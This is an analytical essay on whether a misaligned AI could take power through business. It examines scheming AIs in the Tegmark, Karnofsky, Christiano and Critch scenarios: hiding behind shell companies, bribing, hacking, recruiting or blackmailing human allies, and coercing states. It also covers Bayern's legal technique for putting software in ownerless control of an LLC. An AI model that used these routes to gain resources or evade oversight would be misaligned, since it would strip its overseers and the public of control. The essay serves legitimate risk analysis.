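# Could a misaligned AI take over through companies, capital and legal standing?

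## What it means for an AI to take over through companies and money

An AI takeover through companies and money is a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system gains lasting power over human affairs by doing business. The system earns profits, signs contracts, hires people, makes loans and wins influence over governments, while those governments still command the police and the army. Better-known accounts of AI takeover involve cyberattacks, engineered viruses or armed drones, but some published scenarios rely on commerce instead.

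The AI in these accounts is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that such an AI need not be conscious or hate anybody. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, and a system can learn a goal that earned the reward but isn't the one they intended. Salib and Goldstein retell the case of an AI trained on a boat-racing video game, whose developers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It never learned to finish the race and instead circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again.

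A misaligned AI might seek money because money helps with almost any goal. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of agents with quite different final aims to find the same intermediate steps useful. The standard example is staying switched on, and another is acquiring resources. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to legal standing. It suggests that an unaligned AI might try to escape from its developers' computers, or might instead try to persuade humans to let it own property, make contracts and bring legal claims.

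An AI takeover is a lasting situation in which AI systems, not humans, decide what happens, and humans cannot reverse it. A very rich company run by an AI does not meet this definition as long as it pays its taxes and closes when a court orders it to. Takeover is also narrower than "loss of control", the term most official documents use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as humans' ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. If trading programs wrecked a country's food supply, for example, the people who depend on it would lose control, but this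 would not be a takeover because no AI would end up deciding what happens.

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans are legal persons from birth, and states have chosen to make companies legal persons too. A few states have extended the status further. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. AI systems are not at present legal persons anywhere that matters for business, and courts and regulators treat them as tools, products or services. Most companies also have limited liability, which means that owners can lose what they put in but don't have to pay the company's debts beyond that. Because companies can own other companies, banks and some public registries must identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the whole arrangement. Control of force means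 command of the police, the armed forces and the officers who carry out court orders.

### Advising, running, owning

People say "an AI company" or "an AI that runs a company" about situations that have little in common.

In the mildest case, an AI advises the humans who run a firm. A manager asks which supplier to choose, reads the answer and signs the order. The manager still has the same legal authority, but their independence can weaken. Similarly, a board that approves every recommendation keeps its legal role, but it is hard to tell what it contributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

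In the next case, an AI runs a firm that humans own. The AI places orders, answers customers and moves money, and it does not have to be a legal person to do this. Chesterman notes that US legislation such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already validates deals that software makes, and when the software errs, the law assigns the error to the user or principal behind it. The human owners collect the profits and can, on paper, dismiss the AI at any time.

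An ownerless firm is a company with no human, and no human-owned company, as a member or shareholder. An AI controls it, and no one has the right to dismiss the AI. Lawyers disagree about whether existing company law allows this. A legislature could reach a similar result by making the AI itself a legal person, which would let it hold rights and duties, sign contracts, own property and appear in court, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the concern that an AI agent could outlive its creator and go on acting, with no one left to answer for what it does.

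A company can be dangerous even if it has owners, because owners often don't control what they own. Owning a company means having a right to its profits and a right to choose who runs it, while controlling it means making the decisions. A saver whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand companies owns a tiny part of each and makes no decisions in any of them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes such chains of ownership as long and full of middlemen who take a cut at every link, with no control left for the person at the end. Even a sole owner depends on the people who run the business to tell her how it is doing, so her right to dismiss a manager is of little use if she doesn't know that she should.

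The gap between controlling property and owning it is very old. Roman law treated slaves as property, yet a slave could conduct business with a fund called the *peculium*, while the master owned everything. Chesterman cites a scholar who calls this arrangement a sort of early limited liability company. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) gives a hypothetical modern case, in which a man asks his AI companion to manage his intellectual property or run his charity. The paper warns that the line between managing someone else's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice", and suggests that for now the law should at most let an AI spend money within fixed bounds.

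A misaligned AI may have little need for an ownerless firm. It might do just as well with an owner who has stopped supervising the firm, or with one it pays to sign forms. The register would then list a human beneficial owner who makes none of the firm's decisions.

### Five steps, and an invented company

Suppose Dana sets up a company, Quillback, to sell scheduling software to hospitals. She puts an AI to work on the code, then on sales, and after a good year she gives it control of the bank account. Nobody intended it, but the AI's goal is to keep as many copies of itself running as it can. For several years nothing looks wrong, because the AI pursues this goal by doing exactly what it would do if it were trying to make a profit for the company.

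As Quillback grows, it lends money to hospitals that have fallen behind on their bills, and later to the city that runs two of them. It donates lawfully to campaign groups that oppose new rules on computing. Then a tax inspector notices that Quillback pays four foreign companies for computing power that no customer uses. A prosecutor asks the bank who the beneficial owner is. The bank names Dana, who cannot explain the payments. The prosecutor starts to draft an application to freeze the accounts.

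The story contains five steps, and each of them could have gone the other way.

The AI first needed legal standing, in the broad sense of being able to own property, make contracts and go to court, either directly or through a company. Dana's company, Quillback, provided this. Without Quillback, the AI could not have opened a bank account or sued a hospital that refused to pay.

Next, the AI had to run the company competently. Many businesses fail even with capable people in charge. If the AI had priced the software badly or promised features it could not deliver, Quillback would have gone bankrupt and left some creditors unpaid.

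An AI that runs a firm well will not necessarily accumulate wealth, because that requires profits that last and compound. Rivals with equally good AI systems could copy the firm's software and drive the price down until those profits disappeared.

Influence is harder to buy than software. The campaign groups may lose their elections, or win them and then ignore their funder. The city may take the loan and still vote for the computing rules.

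Finally, Quillback has to keep what it has when the state resists. If the freeze goes through, the AI cannot pay for its servers, and a court controls whatever it built in the first four steps.

The scenario fails if any one step fails, so it is less likely than its individual steps suggest. As an illustration, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five succeeding would be only about 33% (0.8^5). But Quillback's failure would stop only Quillback. If thousands of misaligned systems were running thousands of firms, a takeover would need only one of them to succeed, or several working together. Having many firms raises the chance of a takeover less if they all fail for the same reason, for instance because every bank in the country insists on meeting a human owner.

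### Property against its own enforcer

The central puzzle is in the last step, where an AI whose strength consists entirely of property and contracts would have to use them against the state that enforces them. Quillback's bank balance, for example, is a bank's promise, and it has value because a court will order the bank to keep it and officers will act on the order. Quillback's loans and its claim to its own office depend on enforcement in the same way.

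Salib and Goldstein's proposal has a similar limit. They want humans and AIs to trade under enforceable contracts, but they concede that the two sides could not credibly sign a contract not to destroy each other. No ordinary court could enforce a bargain on that scale, and after a breach the injured side would no longer exist to sue.

One answer to the puzzle is that the state can always seize. An asset freeze stops the holder from using property, and a seizure transfers it to the state; neither requires the holder's consent. Chesterman describes legal personality as remaining "in the gift of the state", and a legislature that gives can take back. Officials do not even have to find the owner first. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when the owner is hiding behind shell companies abroad. (An AI would be an awkward ship. It may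 run on servers in several countries at once, so there is no one harbour in which to hold it. Its bank accounts are easier to find.)

On the opposite view, the state may not notice the AI, or may depend on it too much to act. Quillback did nothing strange for years, and a more careful AI would not have bought computing power it could not explain. The city also owes Quillback money, and its hospitals depend on Quillback's software. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign corporations cannot vote, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because they would lose the benefits of having them there. *The case for AI property rights* adds that expropriation makes every other owner fear being next.

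Governments can also give power away. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells a television comedy in which a superintelligent yogurt asks the United States for a hundred-year lease on Ohio. The yogurt provides a plan to eliminate the national debt and foresees that the government will botch it. The government then peacefully hands the yogurt supreme executive power in exchange for rescuing the economy. Carvalho thinks the yogurt is better read as a human elite that owns the AI, and he worries about that elite.

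Neither answer settles the matter. Governments routinely confiscate fraudsters' property without alarming honest business owners, so the fear of being next protects a suspected criminal much less than it protects owners in general. But the state can't use its power to seize property until some official has both the evidence and the nerve to act. While Quillback is small, the state could close it in a week but has no reason to. By the time it has a reason, closing Quillback may also mean closing the appointment desks of half the hospitals in the region.

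An AI with property might not want to fight at all. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives both more than 40 percent is better for both. Trade makes peace more attractive still, because it creates wealth that war would destroy. They therefore propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue in tort (the law of civil wrongs), so that AIs have something to lose and thus a reason to obey.

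They also set out when the proposal would backfire. The AI would have to start out strong enough to be a threat but not strong enough to win easily, use its rights to gain more power, and gain enough that it no longer feared a conflict or needed to trade with humans. *Against Coercion* (2026), which would give an AI legal ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and of the computers it needs, raises the same objection to its own proposal, that the AI could use the protection to prepare a takeover quietly. Salib and Goldstein respond by attaching duties to the rights, including a ban on investing in weapons or political influence. That ban works only if someone can enforce it, which again depends on the prosecutor and her application.

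### What kinds of evidence there are

No AI has taken over, through business or any other route, so all the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It also found too little evidence to determine whether and how their capabilities and tendencies would grow into such a risk, and listed the lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps.

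Most existing work addresses only one step of such a takeover. Legal analysis and draft laws address standing, and can establish whether an AI could control a company but not whether the company would make money. Simulated businesses and a few real ones test competence, on a small scale and with humans nearby who can switch the system off. Economic models address the accumulation of wealth, though their results depend heavily on the returns the modeller assumes. Political theory addresses how wealth influences states that still have their armies. Only published scenarios connect all the steps, and their writers chose how each step would turn out.

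History offers the most material on the final confrontation, since some companies came to dominate governments and governments broke others. But humans ran all of those companies, and a king who wanted to stop a merchant could imprison him.

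## Takeover stories in which the AI's main means is business

Published stories of AI takeover through commerce come in two kinds. In the first, an AI that secretly wants power goes into business to get it. Researchers call such an AI "scheming". In the second, companies hand more and more decisions to software because their competitors are doing the same, until humans can no longer change course, even though no human or AI intended that result.

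Quillback's story was of the first kind, and a prosecutor could stop the plot by closing the company. With unplanned drift, she would have no plot to uncover, and if she closed one company, its competitors would take its customers and carry on.

### The Omega Team

MIT professor Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story, also published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is extraordinary at one task, programming better AI systems. They start it on a Friday morning. By nightfall it has redesigned itself several times, and they put it to work earning money.

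The first money comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs such as transcribing recordings. The Omegas have spent months opening thousands of accounts in the names of people who don't exist. Prometheus writes programs that do the jobs on servers rented from Amazon, and each dollar of server time earns more than two dollars. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the Omegas can double their money three times a day. At that rate $1,000 becomes $1 million in 80 hours. The doubling soon stops, because the site runs short of jobs and the Omegas can't earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention.

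They then look for a bigger market and reject computer games, because a game needs full access to the player's computer and Prometheus might use that access to escape. Films are safer, so they open an online channel for animated series. Within three months the channel earns over $100 million a day. New firms follow, making batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots.

The Omegas, not Prometheus, own all of this through shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and conceal who is behind them. Many people work for these companies without knowing about Prometheus. The supposed film studios in Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk employ only marketing and office staff, who tell visitors that the production team is somewhere else. Scientists receive research reports from Prometheus and believe that colleagues at another site wrote them.

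The Omegas then move into politics by launching free news channels that lose money on purpose. At first they use the channels only to win viewers' trust, and they start to persuade people about two years after Prometheus' launch. Their programme includes tax cuts, open borders and lower military spending, all of which weaken national governments. Meanwhile their companies pay for schools and clinics and find work for people who have lost their jobs. According to Tegmark, they can afford this because the poorest half of humanity had been earning only about 4 percent of the world's income, so a modest share of the profits is enough to win a great deal of loyalty. Parties that support the programme win elections in one country after another, and an alliance of charitable companies gradually takes over the work of governments.

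Those governments still command their armies. Overcoming them is the hardest step in the plan, but Tegmark gives it one sentence near the end, less space than he gives the choice between games and films. He writes that the dictators and others who violently resisted and refused to be bought were "all toppled in carefully orchestrated coups or mass uprisings". A coup needs soldiers who will disobey their commander, and he doesn't explain where the Omegas found them.

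Even before that point, the Omegas rely on more than money. They need false identities to earn their first dollar, and Prometheus later advises them on whom to bribe. At the outset the chief executive warns his staff that governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal the code. So for most of Tegmark's story the state could defeat the Omegas, and only secrecy protects them. Keeping that secret requires a lot to go right: no tax inspector follows the money through the shell companies, no bank insists on meeting the beneficial owner, and no member of the team ever talks. The Omegas also have no rival with a comparable AI, so nobody undercuts their prices.

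Humans direct Prometheus throughout, so the story describes a takeover by the Omegas, not by an AI. However, *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, points out that Tegmark insists Prometheus would sooner or later escape human control. If it escaped late in the story, the companies, the news channels and the world government would already exist.

### What an AI chief executive can order

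The idea of an AI that takes over by running a good business is older than Tegmark's book. In about 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked readers of an online forum how an AI might gain control of physical resources. One participant in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* proposed that it could do so legitimately. The participant imagined that Google's founders had stumbled on an AI, which then invented their search engine and their business model. Such an AI would take its time and avoid discovery until nobody could remove it.

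Another participant doubted that people would let one corporation control a significant share of the world's resources, and asked how it would get around antitrust laws. The same critic argued that a chief executive's authority extends only to what people expect a chief executive to do, so an AI in that position could negotiate a merger but could not hire a group of scientists and tell them to start making nerve gas. A defender of the idea answered that a company like Google could buy up robot manufacturers without giving any reason, and that journalists would spend a lot of effort inventing reasons for it.

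The defender is probably right about purchases, since companies often buy other companies for obscure reasons. But using robots against a government is a much bigger step than owning the factory that makes them, and the employees would have to help with that too. People who don't know about the AI's plan can carry out orders that look like ordinary business, but for other orders the AI needs people who know and cooperate, or machines that can work without human help.

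Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than humans could kill, enslave or confine everyone through numbers alone. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates he used, a developer that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That number is equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and each copy might have the skills of a well-paid engineer or trader.

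In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies first earn money from inventions and from trading on financial markets. They most need a place where nobody can switch them off. To get one, they might recruit human allies to rent servers and buy land, using deception, blackmail or an honest promise of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Some of these allies would know they were working for AIs. The authorities would find the arrangement hard to detect because the property would belong to humans on paper.

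In Karnofsky's story, the AIs need force as well as money. Once they have used business to set up this headquarters, they spend their money on enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack, which many small countries already have, and then on enough robots or weapons to win. They are vulnerable in between, when the headquarters is large enough to notice but too weak to defend itself. Karnofsky argues that the situation could stay ambiguous for a long time, because officials would see that whoever ran it wanted autonomy and was breaking some rules, but not how far they meant to go.

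He also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, which would keep each other in check. He replied that this wouldn't help if the AIs preferred to side with one another against humans. That is true, but he had assumed this preference at the start to ask what would follow from it. The scenario therefore can't show whether AIs built by rival companies, each with its own accidental goal, would work together.

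In some stories the AI turns to other means much sooner. In one, a fictional developer called Magma trains a model to maximise the profits of a real company, AI Test LLC. The model does reasonably well, but dealing with people slows it down, since some of them want to meet in person before they trust anyone. Then it hacks a small Nigerian bank and makes more money at once than it had in weeks of honest trading. Training rewards profit, so the model does it again on a larger scale. The company later has the fastest user growth of any website and adds new features every day, but by then copies of the model are also hacking and manipulating markets on a huge scale. The change of method is plausible, since theft involves less dealing with people, but it also makes the AI easier to detect. Magma's engineers notice that something is wrong within a day of the first large attack, whereas an ordinary,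 honest business might have gone unnoticed for years.

Money has a similarly limited role in the Sable story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable, a scheming AI, escapes from its developer's control and acquires money and human helpers, but the decisive event is the release of an engineered virus. Sable doesn't have to defeat the state's army, because soldiers can't fight an infection. Its reliance on the virus also makes the story a poor test of what wealth can achieve.

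### Useful systems, and armies that stop obeying

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways things could go badly with AI. He thought the usual picture, in which one malicious AI surprises its makers, was probably wrong.

Part I describes an unplanned drift. Machine learning works best on goals that someone can measure quickly, such as a company's profit or the number of crimes people report. These measures are stand-ins for what people care about, and they diverge further from it as the tools improve. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Investors still own the shares and try to do some good with the proceeds, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. For a while people do get richer,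 so thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A state that tries to stop the process falls behind the others economically and militarily.

In Part II some of the AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Developers would struggle to screen them out, because a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well in training. At first these systems are useful. They earn money for themselves and their owners and give policy advice that sounds reasonable. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes the money and disappears. Eventually there is a crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, from which society could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from what follows the crisis than from continuing to cooperate.

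The AIs in this story start out running things that humans own. Everyone works with them, and many people have a rough idea of the danger but can't tell how large it is. Police forces, ministries and armies automate for the same reasons companies do, until one day "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored". Governments have handed the AIs control of force, so the AIs don't need to buy it. The story therefore doesn't have to explain how property owners could defeat the state that enforces their property rights, because by then the enforcers are AI systems as well.

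Christiano said in later discussion that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence" in the post. Some readers had taken the post to describe a takeover without any military element, and he said his choice of word had probably misled people. The post is therefore not an example of AI winning through money alone. He also said that in his median forecast, people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

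Critics said the post was vague about which systems would have to fail, and in particular whether AIs would need to control armies or basic infrastructure. They also questioned the moment when the systems turn, arguing that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from chaos and so would have a reason to police the rest. One critic observed that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but nobody worries about it because they have no way to coordinate. A reply pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders became independent rulers without needing a joint plan. This case shows that a shared opportunity can be enough, but the commanders already had troops, which an automated bookkeeping firm does not have.

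Christiano later explained, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), why he thought people would be unable to reverse the process. He compared it to handing work over to 100 billion new employees. By then humans would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees would be collectively strong enough to refuse. If the AIs count as "people", nearly everyone who does anything in the world would not want to go back. Of the two obstacles, only the employees' strength involves force. Dependence on their work could stop a government even if its army was intact, much as the city in the Quillback story could not close the firm without closing its hospitals' appointment desks.

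### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, based a story almost entirely on this kind of dependence in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems are involved and none dominates. A "robust agent-agnostic process" keeps going in the same direction whoever carries out each part. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

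The story begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it start to lose business. Largely automated firms in materials, construction and utilities can deal with each other faster than with firms run by humans. In time they form a production web, a network of companies that can supply all of one another's needs. The remaining employees leave with generous retirement packages. Consumers get plentiful goods at very low prices.

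The companies' money comes from ordinary sales, not from an initial theft or a secret fund. Humans own the companies and sit on the boards, but the board members, though worried, can't keep up. The companies switch from banks to digital currencies because banks are slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. The courts are little help either, because American competition cases mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human interests, their facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs". The companies then use up farmland, water and oxygen until humans die out.

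This version stops relying on money when it describes the facilities as "well-defended". Critch doesn't explain who defends them, or how a company came to have defences that could hold off an army. A second version better explains why governments don't stop the companies. In it, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments still have their armies but don't use them, because they find that a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

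Critch also tells a fast version, which takes about two years. Programs called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, arrange deals between human companies and take a cut in a digital currency. Some of them run anonymous news sites and publish true but carefully chosen information, which makes companies more willing to deal with the DAOs. One DAO does well on the stock market, buys controlling shares in major property companies and starts giving houses away, 10,000 a day at first. It hires about 100,000 carpenters. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. Then the DAOs negotiate nuclear disarmament, and some heads of state are "visited by lethal autonomous drones to encourage their compliance". The DAOs have no weapons before this point in the story, and they need them here because gifts and good publicity could not persuade every nuclear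 power to disarm.

Christiano objected that the story never explains why the firms stop serving their owners. A company that does what its shareholders want can be fully automated, trade with other automated companies, produce as much as any rival and then hand over the proceeds. If food were running out, an AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders would try to secure food for them, just as it secures electricity for its factories. It would at least tell the board what was happening. The story looked to Christiano like ordinary misalignment inside each firm, with competition between firms as background.

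Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree and that competition wears it down. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's course. The meetings are slow, and rival companies have dropped theirs, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without meeting. Every board would prefer that all the companies kept the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. He warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

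The sum is correct, but it applies only if the errors accumulate uncorrected, and shareholders who notice that their dividends have stopped have a strong motive to correct them. The two men disagree about how much of an advantage a company gains by no longer consulting its owners. Both accept that in the long run keeping humans alive and comfortable would cost an automated economy very little, but Critch thinks that firms without that expense could still pull ahead in the early years, when competition is fiercest. If the advantage is small, governments could remove it with a modest tax or a rule that boards must meet, though they would have to apply the rule in most countries at once or the firms would move. The theory of gradual disempowerment extends this argument from companies to the state.

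### What a story can prove

Writing a scenario out in full helps an author check that its steps fit together. Tegmark, for example, has to consider how much work one website can supply and what the office staff in Yakutsk believe they are doing. Writing it out also shows which steps the author couldn't explain, such as a coup with no soldiers. Such a gap doesn't prove that the step is impossible, since someone else may explain it later.

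A scenario can't show that its events are likely. As with Quillback's five steps, each added detail makes the whole less probable, even though it makes the story easier to picture. Christiano acknowledges this of his own post: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." The same is true of any precise vision of a good outcome, so the improbability of one story is little comfort. Suppose there were a thousand mutually exclusive routes to takeover, each with a probability of one in ten thousand. Each would be far-fetched, but the chance that one of them happened would be 10 percent. Nobody knows, though, how many routes there are or whether one in ten thousand is close to the right probability.

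Participants in the 2014 discussion disagreed about whether such stories were worth collecting. One called *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* an invitation to tell horror stories in the dark, because it didn't specify what technology existed or what the AI wanted. Someone answered that governments also ask experts to imagine the worst. Someone on the critic's side replied that such exercises generally start with a long list of assumed conditions.

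In another participant's parody, set in 1920, an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human with a slide rule can compete, so the AI does the calculations for all the big companies and takes over the world. Machines later took over nearly all of the world's arithmetic, but their makers sold them to everybody, and nobody gained control of the world by owning one. The parody works because it gives the AI a future technology and leaves everyone else with the old one. Tegmark's story largely shares this flaw. Critch's has much less of it, since all his companies can buy the software.

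Critch also tries to make his conclusion depend less on any particular detail. He retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. This is better than a single story because it shows that the order of events isn't essential to the plot. But the versions aren't independent pieces of evidence, since in all of them Critch assumes that companies automate faster than governments can agree on a response.

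## Legal analysis: whether an AI can control a company under existing law

An AI isn't a legal person, so it needs a company to do business. Some American lawyers think existing company law already lets an AI control a company that no human owns.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) suggested giving a company to software that holds its own money. Bitcoin, a digital currency that no bank or government runs, lets a program hold and send funds without a bank account, and so without a bank's identity checks. A program that managed vending machines could keep its takings in Bitcoin, but without a company it could not own the machines or sue a supplier who failed to fill them.

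He chose the LLC because the statutes governing it are flexible. Its owners, called members, set its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. An LLC can also operate without a board of human directors, which a traditional corporation normally needs.

### How to leave a company to a program

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps for putting an AI in control of an LLC. Suppose Dana, the founder of Quillback, wants to hand the business over to its AI permanently. First, she forms an LLC with herself as the only member. Second, she has it adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as the AI directs. Third, she transfers the computers that run the AI, and any intellectual property in it, to the company. Finally, she withdraws as a member. The company keeps all its legal powers, but no human has a right within it to overrule the AI.

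The program could be as simple as a broker of cloud storage, but it would need some way to answer lawsuits, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the company.

Dana's withdrawal is the problematic step because LLC statutes have rules for companies that run out of members. Minnesota's statute, as Bayern quoted it in 2019, dissolves an LLC by default after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". This wording comes from a model act that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for states to copy. New York's statute dissolves the company as soon as it has no members, with some exceptions.

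Bayern replies that the 90-day limit is a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't replace it. He also points out that dissolution begins a period of winding up, which can last for years, and that the company can still sell assets and bring lawsuits in that period, possibly with the program in charge. Winding up would not help an ambitious AI much, though, because the company is supposed to be finishing its business, and a court would have good reason to intervene if it kept expanding.

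His stronger answer is to use two companies. Dana forms LLC A and LLC B, each with an operating agreement that puts the program in control. She has each company admit the other as a member, and then she withdraws from both. Each company's only member is now the other company, so the rule about companies without members does not apply.

Corporate law has a defence against this kind of loop. Directors once used circular shareholdings to keep themselves in office, and statutes now generally stop a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. Most LLC statutes have no such rule. Even if they did, A and B would not need to vote, since their agreements already leave every decision to the program.

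### What the critics dispute

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who wrote *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). By Bayern's account, Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Scherer also expects judges to reject the scheme as absurd, because legislatures wrote these statutes for businesses that humans run.

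Bayern answers that the same New York statute provides for periods when an LLC has no members, so the definition can't rule them out. Virginia allows people to form an LLC before it has any members. Lawyers use this kind of rule to create "shelf companies", which they register in advance and keep until a customer wants one.

These examples show that an LLC can exist without members, but not that it can do so forever. A judge could accept that a shelf company has no members until it gets an owner, and still refuse to let an operating agreement extend the 90-day period indefinitely. Bayern cites no court ruling on an ownerless company that software controls, so any prediction is a guess about how judges would rule.

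The loop of two companies is harder to dispute. In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018) questions Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies but accepts that the loop would work. His agreement is some evidence for it, because he considers the result a threat to humanity and would presumably have liked to find a flaw.

Scherer also seems to concede much about practice. Bayern quotes a 2017 blog post in which Scherer wrote that he saw nothing in the statutes that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup". Bayern takes this to mean that determined people could put software in effective control, whatever a court might say about the theory. Operating agreements are private, and nobody has to file them with the state, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it.

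Bayern also asks who would sue. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC. It's not clear what wrong they have suffered, or what a court should do with the house. Undoing the sale would give the previous owner a windfall, and a company with millions of customers would be even harder to unwind.

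This argument is good when applied to neighbours but weaker when applied to governments. Bayern accepts that the state can regulate an ownerless company, sue it or seek its dissolution, as it can with any other company. A prosecutor who suspects fraud can ask a court to freeze the company's account without first resolving legal questions about its membership.

### Why one willing state may be enough

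American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs relations among its owners and managers. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1982 that "only one State should have the authority to regulate a corporation's internal affairs". A company formed in Delaware can therefore operate in Ohio under Delaware's rules about who may run it.

Bayern concludes that his technique needs to succeed in only one state. If Minnesota's courts rejected it and Virginia's accepted it, founders would form their companies in Virginia and still do business in Minnesota. A company ordinarily has to register in each state where it operates, but Bayern (2017), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, notes that registration doesn't normally change the company's internal rules. Companies that fail to register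 often face little more than a temporary bar on suing in that state's courts.

LoPucki adds that a company can change its governing law after it has started doing business. It can merge into a company formed elsewhere, sell its assets to one or, in many places, convert to one, without moving its offices. An AI could also keep copies of itself in companies in several jurisdictions. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning AI-controlled companies, and says that an AI with a company in each would expect one to survive. One is the average number of survivors, and the chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10) if the bans are independent. It would be lower if the same scandal led many legislatures to act together.

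LoPucki surveyed eight foreign jurisdictions, including Germany, China and the Cayman Islands, and found their laws less permissive. None allowed a company without members or shareholders, but all let other companies fill that role. Five required those companies to designate humans to act for them. In most cases the owner could dismiss these humans at will, so he regards them as little more than hired agents.

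The internal affairs doctrine protects only a company's internal arrangements. Ohio ordinarily won't require a Delaware LLC to have a human member, but it can tax the LLC, inspect its premises and prosecute the people who work for it. Ohio could also refuse certain licences to any company that can't name an accountable human. Congress can set rules for companies in every state. So Bayern is probably right that one permissive state could keep the legal form available, but the form alone would not protect an AI's business in the states where its customers live.

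### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation. He expects people to create such companies for both ordinary and malicious reasons. A terrorist might want a business that finances attacks. A wealthy person might trust software more than a charity to follow their instructions after their death. Other founders might want income or praise for their products, and some would do it out of curiosity, as the writers of computer viruses often have.

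Founders might also want to avoid blame. If someone tells an algorithm only to maximise profit, gives up control and later learns that it committed a crime, prosecutors may struggle to prove that the founder intended the crime.

These founders don't need to want an AI takeover, or even to know that the AI is misaligned. An AI that already controls one company can form others without finding another founder. LoPucki quotes Bayern, who compares legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on.

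Bayern, who favoured letting people experiment with ownerless companies, argued that they add little danger because an AI with one willing human collaborator can already do nearly everything it could do through such a company. LoPucki replied that a collaborator is a weakness. Almost any human will refuse to go beyond some point, and the state can threaten her with prison, while friends and relatives can also put pressure on her. A program cannot be imprisoned, and it may have no reason to avoid being shut down except that this would prevent it from achieving its goal. Copying a program is also easier than finding, assessing and motivating a human accomplice.

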